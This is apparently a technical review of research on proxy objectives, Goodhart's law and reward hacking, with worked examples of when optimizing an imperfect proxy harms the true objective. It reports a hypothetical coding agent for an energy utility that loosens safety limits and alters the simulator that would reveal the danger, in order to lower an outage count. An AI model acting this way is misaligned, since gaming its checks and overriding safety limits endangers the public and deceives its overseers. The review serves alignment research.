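Here m₁ and m₂ are the marginal values to the school of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The terms c₁₁ and c₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes harder for the teacher as the teacher does more of it, and c₁₂ measures how much doing more of one makes the other harder. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the test scores.

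The teacher does some higher-order teaching without being paid for it, up to the point where more would be a burden. From that point, each extra unit of effort on basic skills changes effort on higher-order thinking by −c₁₂/c₂₂. The numerator, which is the part that matters for proxies, is therefore the school's gain on the measured task minus its loss on the unmeasured one.

Suppose the tests have no noise, m₁ = m₂ = 1, and c₂₂ = 2. If the two kinds of teaching are substitutes, with c₁₂ = 1, the best α is 0.5. If they have no effect on each other, with c₁₂ = 0, the best α is 1. If they are complements, with c₁₂ = −1, it rises to 1.5, because paying for basic skills also produces more higher-order teaching. If they are substitutes and higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, with m₂ = 3, the best α is −0.5, which means penalizing high test scores.

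Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that are perfect substitutes for the worker, who cares only about total effort. A building contractor can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, or be careful and courteous, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without any care. Suppose its value is the square root of (hours on care × hours on timeliness), and that the contractor willingly works 10 hours for a fixed fee. Having no preference between the tasks, the contractor will follow an instruction to split the hours evenly, which makes the job worth 5. Any bonus for timeliness moves all the hours to timeliness, which makes the job worth 0. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

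### More is always better

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that V rises with every attribute. The June 2020 supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, introduces this assumption with the phrase "without loss of generality", which the published paper drops. Reversing an attribute's sign makes the assumption hold for things people want less of, such as pollution, but not for things they want in moderation, such as warmth in a room.

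The results depend little on this assumption, though. Theorem 1 holds for any V, and the proof that compactness leads to loss uses no property of V except continuity. Both results require a proxy that always increases with each included attribute.

If the proxy has a target instead, the exchange argument can fail. Suppose the designers in the two-attribute example reward closeness to x = 3. The system reaches 3 using 8 of its 20 units, and lowering y can't improve its score. A target near the top of the range gives much less protection. If the target is x = 4.3 and y can go below 0, the system has to lower y to −1.73 or below to reach it, and V ends at 2.57 or less.

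### Reaching the highest score

All of these theorems, including Neth's, describe a system that reaches or approaches the highest available score. They give no rate, so they apply equally to a system that takes a day and to one that takes a century. Neth considers Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to hope that everyone will be dead before proxies fail. The theorems also don't guarantee that optimizing the proxy helps at first. From (4, 2), which is already on the edge of the budget, any increase in x lowers V immediately.

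Stopping slightly before x reaches its maximum can prevent nearly all of the damage. If y can fall to −100, a system that maximizes x leaves V at about −96. If it stops when x is 0.01 below its maximum, and lowers y no more than it must, V is 1.46. But the score doesn't depend on y, so a system that wastes resources could stop at the same x with a much lower y.

Marklund and colleagues obtain a related result in a different model, where designers can communicate only a limited number of bits about what they want. Some proxy improves on present performance, however small that number is, if the system's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The result holds only if the policies that look equally good without any of this information actually differ in quality.

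Outside events could also keep a system from reaching its maximum. Neth accepts that this lack of control might stop the omitted attributes from falling all the way, but considers it unwise to rely on this because outside changes can just as easily make a proxy worse.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers questioned

In 2020 the four reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS questioned several of these assumptions. One wrote that the requirement of strict increase in every attribute was "doing a lot of work" and that a quick reader could think more was happening than really was. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as nearly a tautology: going arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. The reviewer recommended a linear utility function and a convex cost function, and raised the paper's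 score after the authors agreed.

The published paper follows that advice only in the recommender example, where V is a plain sum and the cost is a sum of squares, and leaves the theorems in their general form. The same reviewer called additive separability an "incredibly strong assumption", but this criticism affects only Proposition 1, since neither theorem assumes separability.

A second reviewer called the assumption that V is continuous and strictly increasing unjustified, and the published paper still gives no argument for it. The lack of justification matters more for the cost function. The loss can occur even if V isn't increasing, but the farm example shows that it occurs only if lowering an omitted attribute frees usable resources.

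A third reviewer objected mainly to the proposed remedies, which require people to know V, and to a claim that the paper had shown interaction with people to be necessary. The published abstract calls some interaction only "desirable". The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper lists applicability to current systems among the open concerns, but recommends acceptance because the paper formalizes "accepted lore" in a new way.

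The fourth reviewer rejected the setup because it assumed a general-purpose AI, while real systems had specific, tested tasks. The recommender example partly addresses this objection, since a recommender is a narrow system that still divides a limited resource. General-purpose agents have also become common since then. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, mapped to a single value, can capture human preferences, which may be qualitative or leave some options unranked. The published paper doesn't address this second objection. Neth's Actual Balance partly addresses it by requiring only a ranking of states, which may have gaps, but it still describes each state as a list of numbers.

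## Is a goal that is almost right safe to maximize?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern subset proxies, which leave out some of what people value. A more careful designer might include all of it and make only small errors.

In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". In one example, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, and spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. In another, a mind pursues the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. Yudkowsky holds that more than one possible omission would ruin everything, but not that every omission would.

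The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts for its supporting argument. Each example lacks one thing, and the loss is nearly total because of how the remaining values combine. If V is a sum, as in the recommender example, leaving out one attribute of four lowers V only from 20 to 17.3. If V is a product, V is zero whenever any attribute is zero. Suppose V = x × y in the two-attribute world with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and lower bounds of 0. The best state is still x = y = 3.32, where V is 11.0. A system that maximizes x alone ends at y = 0, where V is 0. Yudkowsky in effect claims that human values contain several factors of this kind.

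### Errors that are small everywhere

A reply titled *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while people are defining them but fairly robust once they are fully defined. Suppose a system maximizes V + W, where V measures the fully defined values and W is an irrelevant function that always lies between 0 and 1. The system will sacrifice V for W whenever that raises the sum, but it never gives up more than one unit of V, because W can't rise by more than one. If the best attainable V is 100, the system reaches at least 99.

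The same reasoning covers any proxy whose error is small at every outcome. If the proxy U and the intended objective V never differ by more than ε, maximizing U gives a V within 2ε of the best, because U can overstate V by at most ε at the chosen outcome and understate it by at most ε at the best one. This shortfall is usually called regret, and it is the same quantity as Neth's ideal proxy loss.

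It is hard to know that the error is small everywhere. People can estimate how often a proxy is wrong, or how wrong it is on average, by testing it on a sample of outcomes. But a single badly scored outcome, which a sample can easily miss, is enough to break the guarantee.

### The thin spike

Cross and colleagues study what a test of this kind can rule out. In their model, researchers train a system until its proxy U passes a test of similarity to V, and then let it optimize the world. They call U η-catastrophic if, for any starting probabilities and any optimizer, expected V ends at or below the number η as optimization power grows without limit. They call U catastrophic, without the η, if it takes V to its lowest value. The definition is strong because a proxy that ruins V under only some optimizers doesn't meet it.

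In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, V and U both lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which they disagree. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches.

| Switches | V | Catastrophic proxy U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

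The proxy is wrong about only one of the four states, yet a system that maximizes it crashes the trains. For any V that is below 1 everywhere and not constant, there is a proxy that is wrong about a single state and scores the worst state highest. A 25% error rate is easy to notice, but 20 switches have about a million combinations, and a proxy that misjudges only the worst one is right about 99.9999% of them.

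A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if people regard some states as perfect, meaning that V is exactly 1 there. It must then score every perfect state wrongly as well as the worst one, since an optimizer could otherwise settle on a perfect state that still has the top score. With 100 states, 10 of them perfect, and V taking at least three different values, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 11. However, a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and leaves the perfect states alone isn't catastrophic by the definition, but an optimizer that breaks ties badly could still choose the worst state every time. The extra errors are also necessary only because scores can't exceed 1. If the proxy could give the worst state a score of 2, that one error would be enough.

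Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, no test of this kind rules out every catastrophic proxy. Here a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the true objective V and the proxy U are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. U passes the test if it differs from V by more than a tolerance α on less than a fraction β of randomly drawn states. For every V, and every positive α and β, some catastrophic proxy passes.

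The proof constructs such a proxy. Suppose the state is a single number x between 0 and 1 and the intended objective is V = x, so x = 0 is the worst state. The proxy may differ from V by more than 0.1, but only on fewer than 0.1% of states.

1. Flatten the ends of V, replacing every value below 0.05 with 0.05 and every value above 0.95 with 0.95. This changes no value by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
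2. Within 0.0004 of the worst state, make the proxy climb steeply until it reaches 1 at x = 0.
3. Within 0.0004 of some other state, here x = 1, make the proxy drop to 0, so that it covers the whole scale as V does.

The two spikes take up 0.08% of the states, so the proxy passes. Someone who checks 1,000 random states has a 45% chance of missing both spikes. But the highest score is now at x = 0. The Boltzmann optimizer, starting from equal probabilities for all states, gives these results:

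| Optimization power k | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The proxy works almost perfectly up to k = 100, because the spike is so narrow that it holds only about 1% of the probability. By k = 300, the spike holds nearly all of the probability. A tighter test only forces the spike to be narrower, and a stronger optimizer then finds it.

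The theorem assumes that the testers draw states from a continuous distribution, so that a small enough region has as little probability as the construction needs. If V has a single worst state and the testers always check it, no proxy that passes can push V to 0. But a spike right next to that state can still push V arbitrarily close to 0.

Measuring the average error instead of the error rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each outcome has a probability of at least p under the testing distribution, and the average error is E. All of the error could fall on one outcome with probability p, where it would equal E/p, so this reasoning only guarantees that regret is at most 2E/p. With a million equally likely outcomes, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.00000005. If outcomes are continuous, p is zero, and a low average error guarantees nothing about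 regret.

The underlying problem is that a capable optimizer concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes, which a test that samples ordinary outcomes may almost never include.

### Wrong weights

The spiked proxy rewards a state that is bad in every way. A tradeoff proxy can't do this if V and the proxy both rise with every attribute. Its only errors are in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

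Cross and colleagues show that when the feasible states form a bounded region, the damage such errors can do depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute always means lowering another. Some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic exactly when V is at or below η somewhere on this frontier. The worst outcome that maximizing a tradeoff proxy can guarantee is therefore the lowest value of V on the frontier.

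Suppose a state has two nonnegative attributes, a and b, and is feasible when a² + b² ≤ 1. The feasible states form a quarter of a disc, and the frontier is its curved edge. Let V = 2a + b.

| Proxy U | Final a | Final b | Final V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (the same as V) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| a + b | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| a + 2b | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| a + 10b | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| a²/4 + b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

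The best attainable V is 2.24, and the worst point on the frontier, where a = 0 and b = 1, gives V = 1. Maximizing the last proxy leads to that worst point even though the proxy still rewards a, because near the top of the disc, raising a slightly from 0 reduces b by enough to lower the proxy overall. The result is as bad as maximizing a subset proxy that ignores a. No tradeoff proxy can bring V down to 0, its value when both attributes are 0.

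The table also shows that moderately wrong weights cause moderate losses. Weighting the attributes equally understates the relative importance of a by a factor of two but reduces V by only 5%. If the weights are only slightly wrong, the proxy's error is small at every state in a bounded region, so the 2ε guarantee applies. The theorem allows much larger losses because its test requires only that the proxy increase with each attribute, however wrong the weights are.

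Cross and colleagues describe a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, where both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction matter. If the system maximizes a certain proxy that rewards both, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The shape of the feasible region affects how bad the result of maximizing a tradeoff proxy can be. The result can be the worst feasible state only if there is a state that, compared with any other, is better in one attribute and worse in another. Every state has this property if a fixed budget must be spent entirely on a and b, so that a + b = 1. If V = 2a + b, the worst state is then a = 0, b = 1, and maximizing a + 2b selects it. At the other extreme, if one state is best in every attribute, maximizing any tradeoff proxy selects it. Cross and colleagues consider both extremes unnatural.

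### Proxies that never mislead

One can ask for a proxy that is never misleading during optimization, instead of asking where optimization ends. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if there are two policies, one with higher expected U and the other with higher expected V. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising expected U can never lower expected V. This property doesn't depend on how training moves from one policy to the next, which is useful because that path is hard to predict.

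A proxy is trivially unhackable if it ranks all policies exactly as V does or gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues look for other unhackable proxies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (V = 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (V = 2). Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each with 1 is safe. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen, worth 3. In this example, leaving out or rounding off details is harmless only while the details together matter no more than any one thing the proxy does distinguish.

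These cases are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time and do nothing otherwise. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, this policy has an expected V and U of 0.5 each. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has an expected V of 1 and an expected U of 0. The random policy scores higher on U but lower on V, so the pair is hackable.

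Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two non-constant reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the weights in U and V point in different directions, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. In the example, the change is to clean the attic half a time more and the kitchen once less. When the frequencies that random policies can produce fill a region with some volume, a system can make such a change from somewhere inside it.

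Considering only policies that score within a fixed distance of the best doesn't help, however small that distance, because the set of such policies still has volume. The set of policies that are nearly deterministic but explore occasionally also has volume, so restricting to those doesn't help either.

The situation is better with a finite list of policies, because a small change to a policy may not lead to another policy on the list. Skalse and colleagues state that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to V then always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies, A and B, and V prefers A, then a non-constant proxy is equivalent to V if it also prefers A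 and hackable if it prefers B.

Even then, few such proxies exist. In a small world with two situations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them. Reward functions can produce 12 of these rankings. For each of the 12, a proxy can treat one pair of policies as equal without becoming constant, but this works for only two of the six possible pairs.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for people's broader values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

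The definition is stricter than safety requires, as they acknowledge. It counts a pair as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only about a policy with low U and very high V, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. An optimizer is unlikely to find such a policy, and failing to find it does no harm. The definition also counts even the smallest disagreement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one that maximizes a proxy and a reference policy. A pair is then unhackable as long as its two rewards do not rank these policies in opposite orders, which is much easier to achieve and closer to what a developer needs to know.

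### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Since designers can't specify a perfect proxy, they might settle for one detailed enough to prevent disaster. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for the amount of detail required.

In this model, V gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, regardless of how the system brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. If the designer conveys V to the system in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least as long, in bits, as the information the proxy contains about V. The model doesn't distinguish between a proxy written by hand and one learned from human feedback.

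Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected V of a policy chosen without any information about V or the environment. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected V that results when a fully capable system maximizes a goal unrelated to V. It may be much lower, because the system can rearrange the world to suit a goal that nobody holds.

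A safety threshold lies between the two, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. Under the theorem's assumptions, a proxy that reaches the threshold must carry at least this many bits of information about V:

(1 ÷ p) × KL(t ‖ r)

Here t is the safety threshold, and r is the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. The second factor is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities t and r. It measures how far the proxy has to improve on a random goal. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable system aiming for a particular outcome can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The formula uses the p of the most attainable outcome.

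Suppose t is 0.5, r is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL factor is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. Developers routinely supply far more data than that, so the bound is not an obstacle at these values.

| Attainability p | Minimum information | Storage |
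|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 291 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^15 bits | 291 terabytes |

The bound becomes prohibitive only when attainability is far smaller. Lowering r has much less effect because r enters the bound through a logarithm. Reducing r from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL factor only from 2.33 to about 9 bits.

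### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a toy problem. A fraction r of outcomes are safe, with V = 1, and the rest are unsafe, with V = 0. Each outcome is attainable with probability p, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable.

Suppose p is one in a million. We can imagine giving every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000 and then drawing one label, so that only outcomes with that label are attainable. The system picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. Each label therefore has its own top choice, and the average quality of these million top choices determines how well the system does.

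If the proxy contained no information about V, each top choice would be safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes with that label. V is independent from one outcome to the next, so information about one label doesn't help with another, and a million labels require at least 2.33 million bits. Making excellent choices for some labels and poor ones for others doesn't lower the total, because KL divergence is convex. The designer has to put all this information into the proxy before learning which label will occur.

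### What independence leaves out

The toy proof depends on V being independent across outcomes, and the general theorem makes the same assumption. Learning that one outcome is terrible then gives no information about another that differs from it by a single atom. Human values are not like this, since a short rule such as "don't cause a blackout" settles the status of an enormous number of outcomes at once. Independence makes V a random lookup table, so it's unsurprising that describing V takes many bits.

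Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to a simple form of generalization. They divide the outcomes into cells, with V constant within each cell and independent between cells, so a system can infer V for the whole cell from its value for one outcome. The same bound holds, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

They argue that this changes little. If the outcomes within a cell are similar, then either all of them are attainable or none are, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. If instead each cell has a million outcomes, each attainable independently with probability one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to under 4. With 1,000 outcomes in each cell, it falls to about 2,300 bits. Real cells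 presumably lie somewhere between these two cases. A capable system can usually find some way to keep the lights on even if it can't reproduce a particular sequence of events.

The formula uses the most attainable cell, so the bound is negligible if the system can always reach even one cell. Shutting down and leaving things to the staff might be such a cell.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy utility. The proxy counts outages, and since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor measures how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, not how long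 an outcome's description is. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits, however long each description is. The factor would reach terabytes only if the share of safe outcomes were 2 to the power of minus several trillion.

The theorem still implies that a safe proxy, if the designer must fix it in advance, has to include guidance for every situation the system might encounter. Guidance for one situation helps in another only to the extent that values generalize.

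### Whether training finds the bad proxies

The main objection to these results is that none of them models training. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but not that a training process would produce one. They describe the thin-spike proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about the average proxy, but only under a prior that makes V nearly impossible to describe.

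The thin spike does harm only if training produces a proxy that scores highest at a bad outcome and the optimizer is strong enough to reach that outcome. Cross and colleagues consider unlimited optimization, which guarantees the second condition, so the disagreement is about the first.

One way to estimate the probability of a spiked proxy is to assume that training favours simple functions, an assumption for which Cross and colleagues cite some evidence. A simplicity prior halves a function's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A spiked proxy seems unlikely under this prior because its program must compute something close to V and also specify where the spike goes. If the spike adds 100 bits, the proxy is 2^100 times less probable than V.

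The length of a program depends, however, on the programming language, or in theoretical terms, the universal Turing machine. A language could express the spiked proxy in one symbol and require a very long program for V. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of machine can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. An estimate would therefore need an assumption about which machine corresponds to a real training process, and they leave open which one does.

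A preference for simplicity wouldn't necessarily favour V either, because if V is complicated, the prior gives more weight to proxies simpler than V. Their errors are likely to be broad rather than thin, as in extremal Goodhart. Such a proxy can still pass a strict test on ordinary outcomes if it goes wrong only far outside their range.

There is some evidence that training produces rewards that fit only part of the range of behaviour. Researchers have mostly judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies rewards that pass this test but fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. Such a reward hasn't captured the intended behaviour, but failing to teach a task is much less serious than being highest at the worst possible state.

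## How do the tails of the error decide whether hard selection on a proxy helps?

In Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies, the errors fall exactly on the worst outcomes. If errors instead fall on good and bad outcomes alike, as noise does, the harm depends on how often the error is extreme.

Suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error X, independent of V, is 100 with probability 1/1000 and otherwise 0. Someone scores a large pool of options by the proxy U = V + X and keeps only the highest-scoring.

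| Share of options kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.998 |
| Top 10% | 0.99 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 |

Keeping the top half removes nearly all the bad options. The top 0.1% are the options that score above 50, and all of them have the error of 100. Half are bad, so selecting this hard is no better than picking at random.

The theorems in this area describe the average V of the options with U of at least t, as t rises without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same picture to training, with candidate models as the options and their training score as the proxy. This is a simplification, because gradient descent favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to their scores, as noted in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), a blog post that preceded Kwa and colleagues' paper.

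If X is independent of V, selection never does worse than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the post, gives a short proof. If the threshold is 10, for example, options whose error is 3 pass when their V is at least 7, and the average V of those that pass can't be below the average V of all options. The same holds for every other value of the error, and so for all the options that pass. An independent error can therefore cause nothing worse than catastrophic Goodhart, where V ends no higher than it started.

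### How much a point of V helps an option pass

If one option has V = 1 and another has V = 0, the first needs an error of at least t − 1 to pass a threshold t, and the second needs an error of at least t. The table shows how many times more likely the first is to pass for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x².

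| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.72 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.72 | 1.23 |
| 100 | about 10^43 | 2.72 | 1.02 |

With a normal error, the advantage that a higher V gives an option in passing the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, so almost all the options that pass a high threshold have high V. With an exponential error, the advantage stays the same however high the threshold is. With a power-law error, the advantage vanishes as the threshold rises. An error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 99, so whether an option passes a high threshold barely depends on its V.

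### Same correlation, different results

Suppose V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. Each of the three columns below uses an error that is independent of V and has a standard deviation of 0.087, which makes the correlation between U and V 0.96. The power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1.

| Share kept | V with normal error | V with exponential error | V with power-law error |
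|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The three errors are nearly indistinguishable down to the top 10%. Someone who knows only the correlation can't tell which column applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average V of the options that pass levels off in the exponential case. Once the threshold is above the highest possible V, every option needs a positive error to pass. Raising the threshold then cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of options that pass stops changing. If the average error is 1/λ, the average V levels off at 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ. This is 0.91 for an average error of 0.087 and 0.58 for an average error of 1.

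In the power-law case, average V peaks and then falls back towards 0.5, and the correlation between score and V among the top options becomes negative. This happens because a power-law error that passes some level tends to pass it by a wide margin. With the error in the table, errors above x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 2, an option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, so the V = 0 options that pass have an average score of 3. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 1, so the V = 1 options that pass have an average error of 1.5 and an average score of 2.5. Among the options that pass, those with V = 0 therefore score higher on average, and raising the threshold further removes a larger share of those with V = 1.

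If V and X are both normal, the average V of the selected options rises without limit as selection gets harder. Keeping the top fraction by score raises average V by ρ times as much as keeping the same fraction by V itself, where ρ is the correlation between U and V. With ρ = 0.9, the top 1% by score average 2.40 standard deviations above the mean of V, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% by V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation within the selected group still falls to zero, but extremely slowly. With ρ = 0.99, it remains substantial until selection reaches roughly one option in 50 billion.

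### How hard to select

For a much less favourable case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest keeping at least about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. By their figures, that means selecting no harder than about the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures assume a power-law error and a V with a fixed range, so they don't apply to normal errors, for which harder selection always helps. They are also only a rule of thumb, based on the finding that harder selection stops helping when the share kept is of the same order as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. The derivation treats the variance of V as 1, but a V spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the rule is too strict even for the model it comes from. If the error's tail falls as 1/x³, V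 keeps improving until only about the top 12% is kept when the correlation is 0.9, and about the top 4% when it is 0.99.

The turning point can also come much later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which V and the error X both follow power laws, X has the thicker tail, and X's standard deviation is 1/256 of V's. In this example, harm begins only when selection is as strict as about one option in four million.

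### Two theorems about thresholds

Kwa and colleagues prove two general results for independent V and X.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It has three conditions:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. This means that the chance that the sum of two independent draws of X exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single draw does, tends to 2 as x grows. The ratio is 2 because, as with the two strangers' fortunes, one draw nearly always accounts for a very large sum, and it could be either of them.
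- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some number p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) tends to zero.

Under these conditions, the average V of the options that pass the threshold returns to the average V of all options as the threshold rises.

Their Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It requires that V has a finite average and no upper limit, and that P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows. Average V then rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets harder, whatever the shape of V's tail.

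Theorem 5 depends on how a very high score is likely to arise. Suppose V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, and the score is 10. Then V = 5 and X = 5 is about 9 million times likelier than V = 1 and X = 9. If both instead exceed x with probability 1/x², V = 1 and X = 9 is 21 times likelier than V = 5 and X = 5. At a score of 100, a split of 1 and 99 is about 16,000 times likelier than 50 and 50. With tails this heavy, an extreme score usually comes from a single huge value, and if the error has the thicker tail, that value is almost always the error.

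The proof divides the options that pass a high threshold into four groups by V:

1. Options with very low V need an even larger error to pass. There are few of them.
2. Options with ordinary V pass thanks to a huge error. The chance of such an error hardly differs among them, so they pass in almost the same proportions as they occur in the pool.
3. Options where V and X are both large are rare, for the reason just given.
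4. Options whose V alone is close to t are much rarer than errors of that size.

The second group dominates, so the average V is the same as without selection. The fourth group is why p must be above 1. Each of its members has a V of about t, so the group would still raise the average unless it were more than t times rarer than the huge errors.

Theorem 6 follows from comparing options with V below some level c to options with V above c + 1. The better options need at least one point less error to be selected. As selection gets harder, the chance of the larger error shrinks towards zero relative to the chance of the smaller one, so options below c disappear from the selected group. This holds for every c, so the average V of the selected options grows without bound.

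### Cases between the theorems

An exponential error meets the conditions of neither theorem. If V is normal with standard deviation 1 and X is exponential with mean 1, average V levels off at 1 as selection gets harder, although V has no upper limit.

Some heavy-tailed errors also satisfy neither theorem. Suppose we extend the first example so that X is 100 once in a thousand times, 10,000 once in a million times, a million once in a billion times, and so on. This error is heavy-tailed, but the average V keeps alternating as the threshold rises. It is about 0 at a threshold of 50. At a threshold of 100, which excludes the bad options with an error of 100, it is about 0.998. At 5,000 it is about 0 again. Theorem 5 requires X to be subexponential, which rules out such jumps.

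When V is heavy-tailed too, the result depends on how the two tails compare. If V and X have the same power-law tail, a very high score comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X, with even odds. If V has the thicker tail, a high score usually comes with a high V. If X has the thicker tail, the result depends on how much thicker it is. For example, when the probability that X exceeds x falls as 1/x³, average V returns to its starting level if V's tail falls as 1/x⁵, but keeps rising, roughly with the square root of the threshold, if V's tail falls as 1/x^3.5.

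El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation at the top turns negative whenever the error has a thicker power-law tail than V, but the constant in their formula has the right sign for this only if the exponents differ by more than 1. With a smaller difference, the correlation is positive, which is consistent with V continuing to rise. This is the same boundary as in Theorem 5, which requires p > 1.

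They also report a surprising numerical result for a log-normal error and a V between 0 and 1. V rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the calculation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 implies that V must eventually fall back to 0.5, because a log-normal error is subexponential.

Kwa and colleagues check their theorems by simulation. For each N up to 65,536, they draw N options, take the one with the highest score, and repeat this 100 times. V's standard deviation is twice the error's. With a normal error, V rises steadily with N. They also test a log-normal error and two errors with power-law tails, each with a normal V and with a heavier-tailed one. In five of these six cases, V starts to fall once N reaches about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where V's tail is closest to the error's, the peak comes much later. When the error's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite,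 selection barely raises V.

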